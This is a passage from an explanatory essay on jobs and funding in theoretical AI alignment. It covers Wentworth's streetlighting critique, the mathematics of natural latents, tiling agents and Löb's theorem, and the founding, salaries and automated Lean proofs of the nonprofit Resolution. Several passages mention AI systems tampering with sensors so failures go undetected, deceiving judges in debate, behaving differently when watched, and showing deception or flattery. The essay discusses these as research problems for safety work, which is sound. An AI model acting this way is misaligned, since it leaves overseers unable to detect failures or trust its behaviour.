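Only one of the nine, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus, has a clear public connection to agent foundations. He helped announce Iliad's Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March. Nanda had tried theoretical alignment research and disliked it. Jermyn co-wrote a conceptual paper on alignment but chose a job in interpretability. The other six came from universities, a startup and a trading firm, and nothing in their published biographies suggests they would otherwise have applied to MIRI.

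Lucius Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni, who worked on the mathematics of parameter decomposition and superposition, both mentored at a month-long seminar on alignment theory that AFFINE held in 2026, as did Demski and Kosoy. This suggests more overlap between the two fields, but someone who enjoys discussing agent foundations at a seminar may still prefer a job in interpretability.

Past interest is also an imperfect guide to what people would have done if there had been jobs. Kosoy argued that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless. A physicist who started reading about alignment in 2022 would have found a pessimistic institute that was not trying to expand its theory team, and interpretability groups that were hiring. If that physicist never considered agent foundations, the lack of jobs may be part of the reason. Counting only people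 who had expressed an interest would miss anyone who went into interpretability for that reason.

A physics doctoral student described such a choice in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay by the alignment theorist John Wentworth. The student worked on field theory, expected AI to kill everyone, and was willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions. The student's only lead was MATS, which seemed likely to end in easy, fashionable research. One reader recommended the PIBBSS fellowship, and another suggested starting from scratch and paying little attention to existing research. Benson-Tilsen warned that MATS would use up energy the student could spend on the real problem, and said that about $30,000 a year would be enough to start independently. Someone from MATS defended the programme's mentoring but agreed that some fellows ought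 to have one or two years of funding without having to apply for grants. None of these replies mentioned a salaried post in agent foundations.

### Wentworth's case against the field

In his essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He calls this *streetlighting*.

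He described two ways this could happen. In one, funding selects for easy problems even if every researcher is sincere. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been fooled. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and gets small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. After a few years the field is full of people like Bob, whether or not debate was the better problem.

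In the other, people turn away from a hard problem almost as soon as they see it. Carol notices that an AI might tamper with its sensors, which would make some failures undetectable. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to an easier version. Afterwards she tells herself that this is useful progress.

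Wentworth thought that physicists were the most likely to avoid this. He thought the work required roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. A reader suggested that creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years mattered more, as they had for Einstein, who took about ten years to develop his main idea. Wentworth replied that he had chosen physicists mostly because they know many applied-mathematics tools. People usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they have studied and borrowing a method from there. He wanted these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they would not pick up its habits.

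If he is right about physicists, interpretability employers and agent foundations groups need the same people. Simplex and Anthropic were already hiring physicists at salaries that no agent foundations group could match.

Wentworth assumed in the essay that most research is misdirected and referred readers to other posts for the argument. He also acknowledged that his selection story would work just as well if the easy problems were the right ones. The MIRI histories only partly fit the story. Barnett moved from technical work to governance, as Alice did, and Benson-Tilsen gave up on solving the problem himself. But three of their colleagues kept going for years with little money, and nobody in the table is known to have left for interpretability. If researchers did drift towards tractable work, they were probably mostly newcomers.

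*AFFINE*, a retrospective by the organisers of the 2026 AFFINE seminar, describes this pressure on newcomers. Most training programmes expect results within months, so people who might do foundational work choose smaller problems they can finish. The organisers told their 30 participants that nobody would judge them on output, but they did not believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them outright that the seminar was for ambitious theory and that nobody expected much progress in a month.

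### Replies to Wentworth

Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organise the Iliad conference that Wentworth praised as an exception. He was glad Wentworth had enjoyed it, but he objected to how Wentworth dismissed other people's research in the essay. He answered with a parody in which a physicist named John discovers that "provocative dismissal" takes less effort than finding out what other researchers do.

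Wentworth blamed the quality of recruits on university clubs, which he thought supplied the field mainly with ordinary undergraduates. Someone from MATS replied that only about 20% of its fellows over roughly four cohorts had been undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked below personal recommendations, posts on X and several other sources of applicants. This is good evidence against Wentworth's account of MATS, but it does not show how many fellows had the technical depth he wanted.

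Another reader argued that persisting with the wrong problem had probably done as much harm as streetlighting. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and Paul Christiano published 27 disagreements with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If most of these lists are wrong, a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend ten years on something irrelevant. This objection is hard to dismiss, since even the leaders who had sponsored MIRI's agent foundations team stopped expecting results in time. But it applies equally to interpretability researchers, who spent years improving sparse autoencoders before testing whether the autoencoders were useful.

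The harshest critic called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" that had only delayed useful experiments. The critic objected that the theory sometimes assumes unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A defender answered that mathematicians in every science study limiting cases, as machine-learning theorists do when they prove that a large enough network can approximate any function. The defender added that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to do without the boundary. *Embedded Agency* certainly tries to, since its main character has to live inside the world she reasons about. The complaint about computing power is stronger, since even the inventors of logical induction called their algorithm impractical.

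Others worried about feedback, because a long chain of abstract reasoning can go wrong at any step, and a theorist who never runs an experiment may not find out. One reader quoted a 2017 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who observed that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. On this view, interpretability researchers are gathering the observations that a later theory will need. But if AI becomes dangerous first, there may be no time to develop that theory.

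Readers were still divided when they reviewed the essay a year later. One gave it a score of −4 and described most of it as someone who likes physics complaining about other people's taste in research. Another gave it +4 and found the account of streetlighting insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also make progress by following their curiosity.

### An old question in a new form

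Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, had compared it to the early language model GPT-2, which many academics thought little of. At the time, nobody could tell whether GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence or merely amusing, and Gao thought interpretability might likewise turn out to be the method that works or a dead end. Wentworth replied that most interpretability research was poor, but that the field's culture was much closer to what he wanted. Given about ten times as much time as he expected, he wrote, interpretability would be "plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment". He and Gao therefore disagreed less about the value of interpretability than the essay's tone suggests.

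Both fields study how a mind represents the world, which is the clearest example of their overlap. Interpretability researchers look for human concepts inside particular networks. *Natural Latents* (2025), which Wentworth co-wrote, is about when a concept in one mind must also be available in another. A *latent variable* is something a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

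Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it in two batches of 100. Alice explains the results with a latent variable Λ, the kind of coin. Once you know the kind, the two batches are independent, and either batch alone is enough to identify the kind with near certainty. A latent variable with both of these properties is *natural*.

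Bob predicts the tosses equally well but thinks in different terms. His latent variable M might describe the machine that made the coin. As long as the batches are also independent once M is known, M must determine Λ. To see why, let p be the probability that Λ has a particular value, given M. Each batch reveals Λ, so p is also the probability that the first batch indicates this value, and the same is true of the second. The batches are independent given M, so the probability that both indicate it is p². But they always agree, so this probability is also p. Therefore

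p = p²

and p can only be 0 or 1. Anyone who knows M can work out Λ, however strange Bob's way of thinking. With real tosses each batch reveals the coin only almost certainly, so the conclusion is approximate too.

If Alice is a person and Bob is a neural network, the theorem gives a reason to expect some human concepts inside the network and a way to tell which ones. Interpretability researchers can then look for them. But it does not guarantee that a network's internal variables make the observations independent, or that the network uses a concept when it acts. One reader of Wentworth's essay found the mathematics respectable but thought it very unlikely that advanced AI would rely on such concepts enough for people to redirect its goals.

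Here, at least, the two kinds of research help each other. Similarly, Simplex calculated in advance what a good predictor should represent, then found that representation in trained networks.

### Questions without a counterpart

Other parts of agent foundations have no such counterpart. Interpretability researchers ask how a particular network reasons, whereas agent foundations researchers often ask how an agent *ought* to reason. In the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills, the agent needs a sound way to consider an action it is not going to take. A researcher could study a language model's internals to learn how it answers the puzzle, but this would not show whether its method was sound. The same applies to updateless decision theory, where no known rule has all the properties theorists want.

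Stable goals under self-modification are another example. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski called this problem *tiling agents* and said it was his main research programme. He wants to know when an agent that can change itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe, even if everything else about it changes. This is difficult because the agent has to trust something at least as intelligent as itself, whose behavior it cannot predict in detail.

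Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent that relies on proofs to trust a successor. Suppose the agent acts only on plans that it has proved safe in a formal system T, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor will find ones that the agent has not thought of. It therefore needs a general proof that any plan T proves safe really is safe. But T can prove "if T proves this plan safe, then it is safe" only for plans that it already proves safe, so the agent can't get that general proof in T. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the last.

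Measurements on today's networks do not solve this problem. Timaeus can track how a network's structure changes during training, but the networks in those experiments do not choose their successors.

Logical uncertainty is a partial exception, because ARC's estimators also deal with it. But they are not a general account of what a reasoner should believe about mathematics, and ARC is too small to provide much evidence about demand in interpretability as a whole.

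Demski has also argued that experiments alone cannot settle when people should trust AI. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, he points out that intelligent agents can break patterns that otherwise hold reliably. For example, a bank's record of no employee thefts from an unlocked drawer means much less if the employees know that the bank is watching the drawer and will soon stop. Demski wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them in a rigorous argument, though he considers a mathematical proof of absolute safety impossible. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make such an argument for trust between agents.

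## 2026: Resolution and new agent foundations posts

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched Sequent, a nonprofit for research on aligning superintelligent AI. Two weeks later they had to rename it Resolution, because a former colleague had launched a startup called Sequent about a month before them. The new name comes partly from Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities, which makes it possible to calculate learning coefficients.

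Geoffrey Irving, previously the Institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, while Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the Institute.

### Why the founders wanted a large organisation

The founders doubted that, before a superintelligence was trained, experiments at AI companies would give good reason to expect it to be safe. A company can see how a model behaves in training and in tests, but not how it will behave in situations nobody controls. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example from his time at DeepMind. His team had trained a chatbot to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after they trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

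Resolution is looking for two kinds of reason for confidence. One is a better scientific understanding of how training shapes a network, which it hopes to gain partly through singular learning theory. The other is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a theorem that a training method makes unsafe behavior tolerably rare given enough data and time. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, where the founders do not expect to prove one. They plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

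Debate between AI systems is a good example of a problem that needs theory. In experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither debater could locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is flawed, and the judge can check only one. An honest debater who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed step, and otherwise the bad argument stands. In the idealised version of debate, the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the flaw. Irving says there is still no good solution for debaters with limited computing power.

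Debate also shows why the founders wanted several fields in one organisation. Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate game, ordinary training may never produce it, so a complexity theorist who designs the game needs help from someone who studies learning. The founders argued that if separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months, they would complete very few exchanges before superintelligence arrived. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their strongest models.

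Resolution is federated to keep some of the advantages of small teams. Each research director chooses the direction, culture and staff of one area and reports to Irving. The first areas are learning theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help supervise stronger AI), complexity theory, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Irving does not expect all of them to succeed, and thinks a few people can be enough for one area.

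The founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that, if they found only obstacles, they would be free to say so loudly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that this independence was valuable (Clark, in *Import AI 461*).

### A $160 million grant

Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder. The founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The base is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the research needs.

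The base alone is 14 times what MIRI spent in its record year, 2020, and about 43 times what Timaeus had for 2025. These comparisons exaggerate the difference, since the grant probably has to last several years. Spread over three years, the base would be $36 million a year, still nearly five times MIRI's record spending.

Some of the money will go to high salaries. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists five levels of pay in Berkeley, from $236,000 to $930,000 a year. Even the lowest is more than the $200,000 maximum that Timaeus offered in April. Engineers in Berkeley get the same rates, while remote engineers start at $141,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*.

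Sixty people at the second level, $346,000 each, would cost about $21 million a year. The base could pay them for five years if Resolution bought nothing else. Resolution also plans to buy a great deal of computing, but for the first few years a lack of suitable people is more likely to limit hiring than a lack of money.

### What the launch says about earlier years

In their launch post, the founders wrote that there were "no large organizations in AI alignment with a theory focus", though they noted that ARC and Simplex were growing. They had an obvious reason to stress this, since they were raising money for such an organisation, but staff numbers support the claim. ARC, Simplex and Timaeus together had only about 33 people in 2026, and many at Timaeus were not mainly theorists.

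The founders also wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. This is more credible than most launch statements because it counts against Timaeus, where four of the founders had worked. Timaeus had missed its own target for frontier models. The new groups had given mathematicians paid work, but by the founders' account that work had not yet changed the most advanced models.

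The founders blamed this partly on scale, since small nonprofits can't easily afford the engineering. The theories may also not be good enough yet. ARC could not fully explain some very small networks, and it isn't clear that more engineers would have helped. Resolution's budget gives the founders a chance to test whether scale was part of the problem.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory either, though he thinks they have gone from being rather dismissive of it to saying they want it. He competes with them for staff, so he is not neutral, but his description fits Anthropic's interpretability posts, which were for experimental work. If he is right, people who wanted to do theory depended almost entirely on small nonprofits, fellowships and universities.

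### The agent foundations team

By early September, Gillen had announced that Resolution's agent foundations team would consist of himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had lost their posts at MIRI a little over two years earlier. Hänni had worked on the mathematics of superposition, so at least one researcher has moved from interpretability to agent foundations.

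The five new posts equal half of the ten full-time equivalents lost with MIRI's team. They are also the closest replacement so far, because the new team intends to continue MIRI's research. One of its first projects is about what concepts are. Another is about trust and legitimacy, and builds on Demski's work on when one mind should trust another.

The third project is to find better foundations for game theory. An older result shows why the usual foundations may not suit AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both do worse than if they had cooperated. In the older result, the players are two programs that can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Let P be the sentence "both programs cooperate".

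1. Suppose P has a proof. Each program, given enough time, finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.
2. So if P is provable, P is true, and this conditional is itself provable.
3. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable.
4. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate.

These two agents reach the best joint outcome because of the same theorem that leads one agent to take the $5 bill. But the argument works only for programs that reason by proof and can read each other's code. Real AI systems will usually be uncertain about each other, and researchers have no generally accepted theory of what such systems should do.

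Gillen thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, but he does not know how much AI will help. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable in general. His best guess is that this work will only make good use of existing models, but he wrote that the team's joining was not an endorsement of everything else Resolution does.

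Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years, which leaves little time for a subject that has moved slowly. He hopes the mathematics is shallow, so that someone could find the right definition in six months or a year. This hope looks optimistic for agent foundations, given MIRI's long struggle with problems like the $5 bill. But Irving thinks parts of the field may also help with scalable oversight and other areas.

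Yudkowsky, who once sponsored the MIRI team, is much less hopeful. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate that August in which he said he expected that neither current institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### Who can get the new jobs

At launch, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In July, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* described it as growing to more than 60 within six months. The board writes its summaries with AI, so this figure may be unreliable. Resolution's search in August for a chief operating officer or operational co-founder, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, also suggests rapid growth.

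In mid-November, the Effective Altruism opportunities board still listed a research scientist post at Resolution, based in Berkeley, London or remote, covering scalable oversight, learning theory and complexity theory. But staffing targets and vacancies do not show how many people Resolution hired, and the researchers who came from Timaeus already worked in AI safety.

The new posts benefit experienced researchers most. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it expects scientists at its two lowest levels to be able to complete a well-defined project on their own. For the philosophy posts, it wanted applicants with a doctorate in a relevant field, such as mathematics or philosophy, or a record of rigorous research.

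A recent graduate of MATS or Iliad would therefore usually have to gain experience elsewhere first, and Resolution may make that harder. Its founders acknowledged that they might hire senior people whom other new groups need, which could reduce opportunities for juniors. They asked for ideas about creating something like postdoctoral positions for young researchers with their own agendas. Gillen's team is a partial exception because it plans to take interns and juniors after it recruits more experienced researchers.

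Other employers of theorists also appeared in 2026. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. Cryptographers define precisely what an attacker must not be able to do, then prove that a system prevents it under stated assumptions. The institute wants to treat AI safety the same way, and to learn whether guarantees still hold when people combine safe parts into a larger system. AIXI Labs advertised for a scientist to test predictions about loss of control and build safeguards based on algorithmic information theory, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Machine Learning Research Scientist*. That job draws on theory but mostly involves experiments.

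### Machines that do mathematics

Resolution is also betting that AI can do much of the mathematics. Models are best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proving theorems, so Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental research. Shortly before Resolution launched, an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

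In October, Resolution presented a proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem that singular learning theory relies on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution's AI agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A researcher first worked with agents on two plans, a readable outline and a 112-page version that split the proof into small steps. A lead agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week. The estimated cost was $135,000, slightly less than Resolution pays its most junior remote engineers for a year.

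The project saved a great deal of skilled labour, but it is not evidence that agents can develop a new theory, because the theorem was 62 years old and the plan closely followed published work. Researchers can now have a computer check new results that depend on the theorem, and Resolution has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

Automation might increase the need for human mathematicians because someone has to decide what is worth proving. The founders suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are still worse at it than the best human researchers. Irving wants "very strong mathematicians and computer scientists and physicists" who can invent definitions while machines work out the consequences, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments.

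Anthropic gave a similar reason for its Residency, which took applications until November 22. It thinks that, as models improve, the ability to set a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most. The programme is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers, and requires no background in machine learning. Residencies last six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline, so the posts are not mainly for people with their own theories.

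Human judgement may matter less than this suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

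This is a serious warning for people whose main skill is improving measurable results. It is weaker evidence about theorists, because the benchmarks already defined success. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is about the right thing. Irving made the related point that developers who make a mistake in improving a model's abilities get a weak model and eventually notice, but they may not get a second chance if they make a mistake in aligning a superintelligence.

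He does not expect people to invent the definitions forever, and spoke of machines eventually supplying that creativity too. He said that his team at the Institute had bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". Some money that might once have funded more researchers will therefore go to computing.

For now, automation probably helps established theorists and hurts beginners. A young mathematician often earns a place in a group by checking details, proving lemmas and finding counterexamples, tasks that agents now do cheaply. Automation also creates a few new kinds of job. Resolution was advertising for a Lean engineer in November, and its philosophers may study which conceptual work researchers can safely delegate to models, and whether they should delegate any.
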